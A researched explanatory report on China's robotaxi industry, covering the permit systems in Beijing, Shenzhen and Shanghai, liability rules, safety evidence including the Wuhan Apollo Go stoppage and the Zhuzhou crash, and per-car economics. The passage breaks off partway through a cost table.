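CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company, is developing a robotaxi called the Eva Cab with the carmaker Geely, but it doesn't carry passengers yet. The companies have built a first engineering prototype and plan mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Line* (2026). CaoCao could offer the cars to its existing customers, whereas XPENG has to find partners to run its service.

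The three meanings of "commercial" separate these companies more clearly than their fleets do:

| Service | Does it charge fares? | Does it run without safety drivers? | Does it make a profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | Yes | Yes, throughout its mainland service | Unknown; Baidu claims break-even per car in Wuhan |
| Pony.ai | Yes | Yes, in Guangzhou's Nansha district | No; the company made a net loss |
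| WeRide | Yes | Probably, in at least part of Guangzhou | No; profit per car in Guangzhou, but a group loss |
| XPENG YOYO | Only in limited trials | Only in tests | No sign of it |
| CaoCao and Geely's Eva Cab | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Apollo Go and Pony.ai were commercial in the first two senses well before November 2026, and WeRide probably was too. The bZ4X launch expanded an existing business, while XPENG's driverless rides were a step towards starting one.

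Apollo Go's claim that its cars cover their costs has weakened since Robin Li first made it in August 2025. The claim is based on its Wuhan service, which stopped completely on 1 April and had not fully returned by November. The Shenzhen service is growing quickly, but Baidu hasn't said whether its cars there cover their costs.

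## What permits does a robotaxi need in China?

China has no national licence for driverless taxi services, so a robotaxi company needs permission from each city where it wants to operate. It usually has to get this permission in stages and from more than one department. A company that already charges for driverless rides in one city may have to start again in the next with an employee in the driver's seat. However, Beijing and Shenzhen simplify the paperwork for cars already tested elsewhere.

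### From test car to taxi

Draft rules from Nanjing set out four stages, in order. In a road test, the company tries out its driving software on roads the city has chosen. In a demonstration, the cars carry people or goods on a trial basis. A commercial pilot lets the company charge for these trips within a pilot area. Commercial operation is regular business, with cars that have passed their tests and meet the transport industry's requirements. A company can therefore sell rides every day while legally still running a pilot, which helps explain why reports described Pony.ai's launch in Guangzhou in such different terms.

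Companies need further permission to remove the safety driver, and they can get it at different stages. A draft technical guide from Shenzhen divides both testing and demonstration into ordinary and driverless versions, with companies moving from simple roads to more complex ones. In Shanghai, Apollo Go and the taxi company Dazhong received a permit in April 2023 for test rides with safety drivers in Jiading district. They later began a fully driverless trial in Jinqiao, on the other side of the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025).

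XPENG received its driverless approval earlier in the process. By August 2026 it could test with an empty driver's seat on some roads in Guangzhou, and in October it received a permit for demonstration operations. That permit lets the cars carry paying passengers, and the industry regards it as the last major test before commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

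### Beijing's conditions

Beijing's autonomous-vehicle regulation, which the city's legislature adopted in December 2024, took effect on 1 April 2025. It sets out this path:

| Stage | What it allows | Who approves it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road test | Testing on assigned roads | The city's economy and information technology bureau; traffic police issue temporary plates | The bureau's review of the application |
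| Demonstration | Carrying people or goods | The same bureau and the police | A completed road test that met the required conditions |
| Safety assessment | Applying for regular automated-vehicle plates and a pilot | The same bureau, working with the transport department and police | A favourable expert review or a test by a recognised laboratory |
| Road pilot | Running a service, such as taxis | The transport department | Qualified staff, an operating plan, data security and the means to pay for damage |

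The operating plan must state the area, the routes, the number of cars and what the company will do in an emergency. The company also needs compulsory traffic insurance, insurance for its liability to passengers, and supplementary commercial cover. If it runs a pilot without permission, the transport department confiscates the income and can add a fine of 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. Shenzhen is stricter about unauthorised tests and demonstrations. Police there impound the cars and fine the company 100,000 to 500,000 yuan.

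Beijing's regulation doesn't give a minimum test distance, but national testing norms from 2021 require at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing in the area concerned before a demonstration, with no traffic violations and no crash for which the test car was responsible. They also require accident cover of at least five million yuan per car.

A thousand kilometres is very little, since a test car running 16 hours a day at 30 km/h would cover it in just over two days. Driving that far without a crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, only software that crashes more often than about once every 330 kilometres. The threshold keeps out very poor systems, but Beijing has to rely on its safety assessment to tell good ones from mediocre ones.

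The regulation has no separate stage for removing the safety driver. It requires pilot programs to have safety officers and staff who monitor the cars from a control platform, and leaves the details to other rules. In practice, cars with an empty driver's seat are already common in the city's demonstration zone in Yizhuang, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026).

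Beijing's transport department and other agencies set the total number of vehicles allowed for each use, such as taxis or deliveries, according to what the roads can carry. The demonstration zone has more than 1,500 vehicles, but that total includes delivery vans, road sweepers and patrol vehicles, so it doesn't show how many robotaxis Beijing has allowed. The zone's vehicles have driven more than 70 million kilometres in tests, up from 28 million in mid-2024.

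### How many cars can one person watch?

For cars with nobody behind the wheel, cities usually require a remote safety officer, an employee in a control centre who watches the cars and can intervene. The transport ministry's December 2023 guidance allows driverless taxis to rely on these officers in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one officer for every three cars.

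Cities can be stricter. Shanghai's testing and demonstration measures, in force since 30 October 2026, initially require one remote officer per car. With approval, a company can reduce this to one for every three cars, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. At one officer per car, a fleet of 300 driverless cars would need 300 officers on duty, so the company would still pay one person per car. At one for every three, it would need 100.

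Jiangmen, a smaller city near Guangzhou, also requires at least one officer for every three vehicles. If regulators keep that limit, a company's control-room staff will have to grow as fast as its fleet, even if the cars rarely need help.

Shanghai's measures also require companies to get someone to a driverless test or demonstration car within 15 minutes if it can't move. That could limit expansion as much as the staffing ratio does, because a company with a large service area would need crews stationed throughout it.

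### Who decides

The ministries of industry, public security and transport set the general framework. A consultation draft of the national testing norms leaves provinces and cities to write the detailed rules and run the tests. City departments divide the work much as the ministries do. One handles the technology, the police handle plates and roads, and the transport department handles the taxi business.

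City governments also decide where the cars may go. Beijing's plan for its pilot zone covered Daxing airport, 225 square kilometres in Yizhuang, and about 143 kilometres of motorways and other fast roads. The city government had to approve any extension.

Districts also make some decisions. Shenzhen's Pingshan district issued its own rules for driverless tests and paid pilots in April 2026. The rules took effect in May and run for five years.

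Companies find this cumbersome. In February, Sun Yin, who chairs a business group in Shanghai, asked the city for a single office to handle approvals and oversight so that firms would not "have to jump through multiple hoops", according to *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026). Sun's proposal covered one pilot zone, so a company operating in 20 cities would still have 20 sets of local rules to follow.

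### The national pilot scheme

In November 2023 the three ministries and the housing ministry launched a national pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person has to be ready to take over. The pilot's conditions don't suit a driverless service, even though it seems the obvious route to a national robotaxi permit.

A carmaker and an operator apply together, and the ministries must first approve the vehicle as a product. The cars may then drive only in a limited area, with a safety officer in the driver's seat, according to the law firm Han Kun's commentary on the notice (2023). The scheme therefore excludes robotaxis with an empty driver's seat, which is why local permits matter so much. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the government had conditionally approved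 two models, both Level 3, by the end of 2025.

The mandatory safety standard that takes effect in July 2027 covers the driving system, so a robotaxi company will still need a local permit to carry passengers, even in a car that meets the standard.

### Shenzhen's 2026 amendment and Shanghai's plan

Global Times reports that Shenzhen said in June it would allow companies to test and demonstrate fully driverless cars on public roads. According to the text of Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles (China's official term for self-driving cars with data links), the city's legislature passed an amendment on 25 May, and it took effect on 1 July.

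Shenzhen's original regulation, from 2022, let only fully automated cars (Level 5) operate without a driver and required one in Level 4 cars. The amended text lets Level 4 cars drive without anyone in charge on board, but only in areas and on roads that the traffic police have designated. The city may also open whole districts, or eventually the whole city, to testing and commercial pilots. Apollo Go had already been charging for driverless rides in Pingshan for three years, so the amendment partly brings the city's main regulation into line with what its pilots already allowed.

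The regulation also describes a more permanent route to approval than a pilot. The city or the national government lists a model in its catalogue of approved vehicles, the police register each car, and the transport department licenses the operator and certifies the cars. To register a car, the company must connect it to the government's monitoring platform and insure it against injury to passengers and others. Being listed in Shenzhen's own catalogue doesn't automatically allow a model to operate in Guangzhou or Beijing.

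In August, Shanghai announced plans for a leading zone where companies would use advanced automated driving at scale in taxis, buses, heavy trucks and logistics. The binding conditions are in measures the city issued in October. These include rules on vehicle approval, registration and transport licences for commercial services, and require a company to suspend its activities immediately after certain serious crashes.

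### Who pays when nobody is driving?

Shenzhen and Beijing handle liability very differently. Shenzhen's regulation names the responsible party, while Beijing's sends the police back to national rules. A draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law takes a third approach:

| | Shenzhen | Beijing | Draft national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a traffic violation? | The car's owner or manager | Left to national rules | The manufacturer or importer, unless it proves that automated driving wasn't the cause |
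| Who compensates the victim if the car is at fault? | The owner or manager, who can then claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect was to blame | Left to national rules | General crash and insurance rules |

If a partner company operated XPENG's robotaxis in Shenzhen and one of the cars ran a red light and hit a cyclist, the city's regulation would make the partner responsible for the traffic violation and for compensating the cyclist. If a software defect caused the crash, the partner could try to recover the money from XPENG. Under the draft national law, XPENG would be responsible for the traffic violation. In both cases, the cyclist's compensation is a separate matter from the violation.

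Shenzhen's approach is easier for the cyclist, who doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, but the partner might have to prove it with data that XPENG holds. The Supreme People's Court partly addressed this problem in September by telling judges they may order manufacturers, operators and others to hand over complete driving records. It also confirmed that people can bring product-liability claims when a defect causes a crash.

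The 2022 version of Shenzhen's rule made drivers liable in cars that had them, and owners or managers liable for fully automated cars without a driver, according to China Policy, a research firm. Since July, owners and managers have also been liable for Level 4 cars, including robotaxis, whenever the automated system is driving.

Shenzhen's liability chapter applies only to registered cars, so it doesn't cover test and demonstration cars, which run on temporary plates. For those cars, the regulation makes the company that organises the test bear "corresponding responsibility" and leaves anything it doesn't cover to national testing rules. Passengers may not know which kind of plate their robotaxi has, and so which liability rules apply.

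Shenzhen can go further than Beijing because it is a special economic zone, whose legislature may adapt national law. Beijing's legislature doesn't have that power, which probably explains why its regulation doesn't address the question. The regulation does require companies to show that they can pay for damage.

### The draft national law

The current Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2004 and assumes that a person is driving. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, began its first reading of a revision on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The public could comment until 26 September, and the revision was still pending in late November.

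Nine of the draft's 170 articles deal with automated vehicles. Before producing cars for the market, a manufacturer would have to pass a test of whether they follow traffic rules. The cars would also need controls to stop the automated system from starting in conditions it wasn't designed for. After a crash, police could retrieve the car's data. If a joint assessment by the authorities found a risk, they could suspend or ban the system or require a recall, according to the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*.

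Holding manufacturers responsible for violations could cause difficulties for a service like Pony.ai's with Toyota, in which Pony.ai supplies the driving software but the car is a Toyota. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) and Xinhua mention only manufacturers and importers. If the final law says the same, Toyota's side might have to answer to the police for a mistake by Pony.ai's software, then recover the cost from Pony.ai under their contract.

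Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) predicts that the revision will provide the national framework that large-scale deployment requires. That seems right for vehicle approval and traffic violations. But the articles in the guide don't create a national permit for robotaxi services, so cities would probably still decide who may run a service, where, and with how many cars.

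### Why cities speed up or hold back

Chinese cities compete for the self-driving industry. The explanatory note to Beijing's 2024 draft regulation presents self-driving cars as a way to upgrade the city's economy, and the regulation as a way to solve the industry's difficulties with commercial operation. Shenzhen's transport bureau acknowledged the rivalry more openly when it explained a proposed revision of its testing rules. It called fully driverless cars a focus of competition between localities, said Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan were clearly moving towards them, and proposed learning from other cities' rules. By its count, Chinese cities had opened about 9,800 kilometres of road to driverless cars and issued more than 710 driverless permits by 2024.

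The central government encourages this too. In September 2026, nine agencies set a goal of large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030. A city that waits may lose test fleets, engineers and factories to its neighbours.

Cities also have reasons to be cautious. A robotaxi that stops in a busy lane delays the traffic behind it, and cheap robotaxis take passengers from people who drive for a living.

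In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Apollo Go's discounted rides were costing them income, and a local taxi company asked the transport authorities to limit the service. Other residents complained that the cars drove too slowly or blocked traffic. Wuhan let the service continue, and it was still Apollo Go's largest in China in early 2026. A technical failure later stopped the service.

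The drivers' fears were reasonable, even though robotaxis have probably replaced few jobs nationally so far. If a taxi driver makes 20 trips a day, Apollo Go's March peak of about 50,000 daily rides replaced the work of at most 2,500 drivers, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. But a few hundred cheap cars in one city can noticeably cut the income of the drivers who work the same streets.

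Robotaxis also create some work. At one remote officer for every three cars, a fleet of 2,500 would need about 830 officers on duty at a time, as well as people to clean, charge and repair the cars. A taxi driver in his fifties won't necessarily get one of those jobs. The companies also have good reason to ask for a rule that lets each officer oversee more cars, which would reduce the number of officers needed.

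Beijing's regulation addresses the problem only in general terms. It requires the city to keep its technology, industrial and employment policies consistent. Officials must also publish a yearly review of how automated vehicles affect traffic and travel, and can use the findings to change where the cars may drive. The review doesn't have to cover taxi drivers' incomes specifically. The cap on vehicle numbers is a stronger tool. It is based on road capacity, but officials worried about drivers could set it low without saying why.

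### National law or local permission?

Commercial robotaxi services in China currently operate with local permission, under a framework that national ministries can tighten at any time. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, argue that local legislation came first because conditions were not yet right for a national law. Relying on local permission has let cities try different rules and companies learn from running real services, but it also makes those services easy to stop.

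Beijing's transport department controls how long a pilot may run, and the city can end a pilot if poor maintenance has serious consequences. In Shenzhen, the police decide which roads are open to driverless cars, so even a company with a full transport licence could lose part of its service area.

The ministries can also act together. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that they paused new permits nationwide after the Wuhan failure, at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* adds that companies couldn't add cars to existing fleets or enter new cities. Pony.ai kept its existing services running but couldn't expand because of a problem with a competitor's cars.

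A company that invests in thousands of robotaxis therefore takes a legal risk that an ordinary taxi firm doesn't. The draft law would reduce that risk by giving driverless cars a clear place in national traffic law. Baidu would probably still need Wuhan's agreement to restore its full service.

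## How safe have Chinese robotaxis been on the road?

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026 that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers. There isn't enough public evidence to confirm or refute that claim for any Chinese service. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide don't appear to publish how many crashes their cars have had or how many people those crashes injured. Outsiders have to rely on company statements and news reports of individual incidents.

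According to 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026), Li said that robotaxis in operation have a safety record about ten times that of human drivers. He seems to have meant robotaxis in general, since he also spoke of China and the United States opening their roads to them, but the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026) applies the figure to Apollo Go. Neither account specifies which events Li counted, over what distance, or which human drivers he used for comparison. A day earlier, Baidu had claimed an excellent safety record for Apollo Go in its quarterly results, but 杨's account of the results gives no crash figures either.

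### Ten times fewer of what?

In August 2025 Baidu said its cars had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident", according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. Fortune credited Apollo Go with 200 million kilometres without "a single major casualty". On its website, Apollo Go claims 330 million kilometres without "a single major accident". None of these phrases is defined, so it isn't clear whether a broken leg, for example, would count as major.

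A liability accident is presumably one for which Apollo Go was to blame. In July 2024 one of its cars in Wuhan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light, according to ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. Baidu could leave that collision out of a count of liability accidents, no matter how badly it hurt the pedestrian. Such a count is an incomplete measure of safety, because a good driver also avoids many people who step out when they shouldn't.

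Baidu could settle much of the question by publishing a count of injuries. Apollo Go's cars had driven 240 million kilometres without a safety driver by August. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 115 reported injuries at the American rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and a service ten times safer would have 11 or 12. The American rate is only a rough benchmark, but the count would still show whether "ten times" is plausible.

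Apollo Go has not yet driven far enough for death counts to show how safe it is. To demonstrate a death rate one-tenth of the American rate, it would have to drive about 4.4 billion kilometres without a death, more than 11 times its total so far.

### What Waymo publishes

Waymo publishes far more data that outsiders can check. In June 2026 it published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Waymo counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reported a newer analysis of more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) through June, which again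 found 82% fewer injury crashes.

The table lists what outsiders would need to check a claim like Li's.

| Information needed | Waymo | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Distance without a safety driver | Published by city | One total, last updated in August 2026 |
| Crashes by severity | Serious injury, any injury, airbag | No counts |
| Human drivers for comparison | Same areas and period | Not stated |
| Type of road | City streets, excluding freeways | Not stated |
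| Crashes that were someone else's fault | Included | Left out of the "liability" claim; otherwise unclear |
| Outside study of crash rates | Yes | None known |

The outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund.

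Most of the researchers' work was making robotaxi and human crashes comparable. American robotaxi companies have to report even light scrapes to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash. 新浪汽车's *Waymo每百万英里发生1.28起事故，自动驾驶比人类更安全了吗？* (2026) reports that the researchers took companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, cases where nothing had collided, and crashes that happened off public roads or with the automated system switched off. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that only about 22% were serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them.

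Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. If 22% of the crashes Waymo reported met the threshold for being counted, counting all of them would have raised its rate to about 5.8 per million miles and made it look worse than human drivers. A Chinese company could also make its cars look better or worse by choosing which crashes to count.

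Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, so chance could easily shift it by a quarter in either direction. Even if it were a quarter higher, it would still be about 60% below the human rate. The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. IIHS relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo, so only its analysis was independent of the company.

In January, before that study came out, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. That now looks too cautious for Waymo's injury crashes but still reasonable for deaths, because even 270 million miles without a death would be slightly too few to rule out the average American death rate.

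Waymo's figures also show that "ten times safer" means little unless the measure is specified. A 94% reduction in serious crashes makes its cars about 17 times safer than human drivers, an 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them between five and six times safer, and IIHS's 68% makes them about three times safer. Li's figure of ten falls within this range. He may have had Waymo's results in mind, but they are weak evidence about Apollo Go, which uses different software on different roads.

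The type of street can matter as much as the type of crash. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, though the sample there was small. Suppose human drivers in a Chinese city have two crashes per million kilometres in the suburbs and six in the centre. If they drive equally far in each, they average four. A robotaxi that stays in the suburbs and has two crashes per million kilometres is as safe as the human drivers there, but a company could call it twice as safe by comparing it with the city average.

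Pony.ai and WeRide don't seem to publish crash rates against a human benchmark either. Pony.ai tells investors how many rides each of its Shenzhen cars provides a day, so it could presumably also report how often they crash. In the US, IIHS had to leave Waymo's competitors out of its crash-rate calculations because it couldn't get their mileage, and it considers the federal reporting system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). But that system does make crash reports available to researchers, and China doesn't appear to have a comparable public register.

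### Chongqing and Zhuzhou

Without crash rates, the best evidence about the safety of Chinese services comes from news reports of incidents. These reports can reveal weaknesses but not how common they are, and minor crashes may go unreported.

On 6 August 2025 an Apollo Go car with a passenger aboard fell into a three-metre-deep construction pit in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing. The Standard reported that, according to witnesses, workers had fenced off the pit with barricades and warning signs, and that it wasn't clear whether the car had hit the barrier. The passenger was unhurt, and local residents lowered a ladder so she could climb out, according to Gulf News' *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China*.

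Baidu replied that safety was its top priority and cited its 100 million kilometres without a liability accident, but it did not explain why the car drove into a hole. Neither news report gives an official cause. If the barriers were in place, Baidu was probably to blame, unless the workers had put them in the wrong place.

The most serious crash in these reports involved a newcomer, the bike-sharing company Hello. On 6 December 2025, one of its robotaxis hit two pedestrians just after passing a crossing in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province. One ended up under the car, which police and bystanders had to lift. Both victims went into intensive care (Ngo, 2025, *China’s first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*).

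Hello suspended the service and said it was cooperating with the investigation. Zhou and Lin reported in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that the police had not yet determined who was at fault. Residents told them that street-cleaning lorries had left the roads slick. An incident record in the OECD's *AI Failures in Hellobike* (2025) attributes the crash to the car's failure to detect a pedestrian who had fallen on the wet road. But an AI system wrote that summary from press articles, so it isn't an official finding.

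Another automated summary, in OECD's *Robotaxi Accident in Zhuzhou Injures Two Pedestrians, Sparks Regulatory Concerns* (2025), describes the car as developed by Baidu, which is probably wrong. Zhou and Lin describe a team that relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology and considered buying Baidu's maps but didn't. It would be unfair to count this crash against Apollo Go, but if Li's claim covers robotaxis in general, it has to include Hello's.

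A week earlier, on 28 November, a Hello robotaxi in Zhuzhou hit another vehicle and then drove on for about 200 metres to its destination, according to its passenger. Chinese traffic rules require a driver to stop immediately after a collision. Customer service told the passenger that a safety operator had intervened, but she had noticed no sign of it. Hello had begun trials in the city in August, two months after entering the business, and already hoped to deploy more than 50,000 cars in 2027.

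### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped all over Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of affected cars at 100 or more. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

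Lu Guanggu was riding on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. After half an hour, a recorded voice told him there was a "network issue". Apollo Go later offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

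Another passenger, Zhou, waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came. Passing traffic police rescued her, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. In an account relayed by 凤凰网, one passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call, and they phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. But a passenger quoted by 金融科技日报 reached an agent within seconds of pressing the button.

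Police reported no injuries. But Wang notes that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary cars, so it may have been partly luck that nobody got hurt.

The only official explanation has been a suspected "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's control system than suffered a fault in their driving software. In July, 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the lost connection had triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. That fits the recorded "network issue" message and the simultaneous stops, but Baidu has not confirmed it. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses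 after long freeze* (2026), and 金融科技日报 found that Baidu still had not explained it in September.

Regulators reacted much more strongly than they had to the pit or to the Zhuzhou crash. They froze new permits and ordered an industry-wide safety review, which finished in late June. Permits then resumed gradually in some cities, with one of the first going to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go cars returned to Wuhan's streets from early July, some with safety drivers. Passengers could book again in August, but only in outlying districts, away from the busiest roads.

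Regulators reacted more strongly to the Wuhan failure than to the Zhuzhou crash, which makes sense even though only the crash is known to have hurt people. Hello's service was small, and the company could withdraw its cars. In Wuhan, the country's largest operator had lost control of many cars at once in its largest market, and other companies' fleets might have had the same weakness.

### Why a fleet-wide fault is different

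Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each breaks down in traffic on one evening in 1,000. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about one car gets stuck each evening and a recovery crew can fetch it. If they all come from one shared server, all 1,000 cars stop together on one evening in 1,000. The breakdown rate per kilometre is the same in both cases, but only the shared fault can block the city's main roads.

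Robotaxis in a fleet share software, networks and a control centre, so a fault in any of these can affect them all. Human taxi drivers may fall asleep or run out of petrol, but this rarely happens to many of them at once.

A fault that stops many cars at once can also overwhelm or cut off the help they need. One crew can reach a single stuck car within Shanghai's 15-minute limit, but reaching 100 cars scattered across a city in that time might take nearly 100 crews. If Baidu had ten crews and each needed half an hour per car, the last passengers would wait about five hours. Phone lines also fill up, which may explain why one passenger in Wuhan got through in seconds and another had to call more than 20 times. If the connection to the cars fails, remote staff can't see the road or move the cars, however many are on duty.

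The driving software is another shared weakness. If one Apollo Go car misreads the barrier around a pit, every car with the same version may misread a similar one, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. But Baidu can correct the error in every car with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

Injury rates leave out most of this. Even an accurate count of injuries per kilometre would include none from Wuhan on 31 March, because police reported none. If a following driver ran into a stationary robotaxi, the police might well blame that driver, and Baidu could still claim it had never been liable for an accident. To document an evening like that, companies would need to report how many cars stopped at once, how long they stood in traffic lanes, and how long the slowest rescue took.

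Waymo's cars also stopped where they were in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, according to 金融科技日报. That failure had an outside cause, whereas the Wuhan failure seems to have begun in Baidu's own system. But Waymo's reported low injury rates for that period don't reflect the disruption either.

Apollo World, at least as Baidu has described it, may not help much with the Wuhan failure. To reproduce it, Baidu's engineers would have to simulate the company's servers, mobile networks and control room as well as the traffic, and then cut the connection to a hundred virtual cars.

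### Backup systems and remote help

Unnamed industry specialists defended the Wuhan cars' behaviour soon after the stoppage. One told the Chinese news site The Paper that the cars had probably run a self-check and stopped on purpose as a safety measure, 金融科技日报 reported. That may well be right, and stopping is usually better than driving on with a faulty system. But a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road at night, rather than on a quiet side street, endangers its passenger and everyone behind it. Zhu said the cars should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that the stopping rule didn't allow for the effect of many cars using it at once.

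Apollo Go advertises "10 layers of safety redundancy" on a company web page, *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*. A backup is useful only if it survives the fault that disables the main system. A second brake circuit protects passengers when the first one leaks, but a second way to call the control centre does little if nobody there can reach the car. Some passengers in Wuhan tried the emergency button, the app and the phone line, and still had to wait for the police. The layers may work well when a sensor or computer fails, but Baidu hasn't published enough for anyone to judge.

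XPENG's answer is an independent on-board backup system. Tingting Yuan, who runs the company's robotaxi business, told Lucia that the cars also have duplicate sensors, software and hardware. If the backup can steer a car to the roadside without a network connection, it addresses the weakness that seems to have been exposed in Wuhan. XPENG has not yet shown this with a large fleet, and an error in both the main software and the backup would still affect every car.

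Remote assistance suits a different kind of problem, such as a single car stuck behind a lorry. Hello also said that staff at its operations centre could control its cars remotely, but in the collision of 28 November the car kept going, although the company said an operator had intervened. Remote assistance probably resolves many small difficulties that never reach the news, but companies can't treat it as the final safeguard, because it depends on a connection and on somebody reacting in time.

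The final draft of China's new mandatory standard likewise required a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. Manufacturers will also have to keep a safety case and update it whenever the fleet grows, the service enters a new area or the software changes, as 潘少颖 explains in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* (2026), an article for the newspaper IT时报.

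Baidu's competitors have welcomed the change in emphasis. A Pony.ai manager told 潘少颖 that the industry has plenty of road data, but that collecting data is not the same as proving safety. A Momenta manager made a similar point about distance driven. Both companies benefit from this argument because they market themselves partly on their own simulators and safety methods, but it is a fair criticism of claims like Apollo Go's 330 million kilometres without a "major accident".

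Nothing in these accounts suggests that companies will have to publish their safety cases, but Baidu could offer its own evidence. It could disconnect a few dozen cars from its servers on a closed road, with other traffic around them, and let outside engineers record where the disconnected cars stop and how long it takes to get the passengers out.

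## Does a robotaxi earn more than it costs?

Pony.ai says its newest robotaxis cover their own running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide makes a similar claim for Guangzhou. Both companies still lose hundreds of millions of yuan a quarter. A robotaxi's fares can cover its electricity, repairs and depreciation but leave almost nothing for research, and neither company has enough cars yet for these small surpluses to cover its research spending.

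### One car in Guangzhou

Pony.ai has published the most useful figures. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), finance chief Leo Wang said the company's newest cars in Guangzhou each brought in an average of 299 yuan a day from 23 rides, or 13 yuan a ride, after discounts and refunds. The average covers only two weeks, soon after the cars entered service, so curious first-time passengers may have raised it. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026) gives a more reliable figure of 338 yuan a day, also from 23 rides, for all of February 2026.

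The daily margin of one car, m, is its fares minus its costs:

m = n·f − V/(365·L) − E − W/k − C − I − P

The car makes n rides at an average net fare f. V is the car's price, including sensors and computers, and L is the number of years it stays in use, so V/(365·L) is one day's depreciation. E is the cost of charging. W is the daily cost of staffing one remote post, and k is the number of cars supervised from that post. C covers ground staff, cleaning and repairs, I is insurance, and P is parking and mobile data.

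Wang called the Guangzhou result breakeven, so costs must have been roughly 299 yuan a day too. He didn't give the price of the car or any individual cost, but in November 2026 he said that depreciation makes up about half of each car's costs, 每日经济新闻 reported. If that was already true a year earlier, depreciation was about 150 yuan a day. Pony.ai spreads the price of a car over six years, which implies a price of about 330,000 yuan.

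The remaining amounts below are assumptions, chosen so that the total matches breakeven.

| Item | Yuan per day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 299 | Published |
| Depreciation | 150 | Half of all costs |
| Charging | 24 | 200 km, 15 kWh per 100 km, 0.8 yuan per kWh |
| Remote staff | 20 | Two shifts at 300 yuan each, shared by 30 cars |
| Insurance | 22 | About 8,000 yuan a year |
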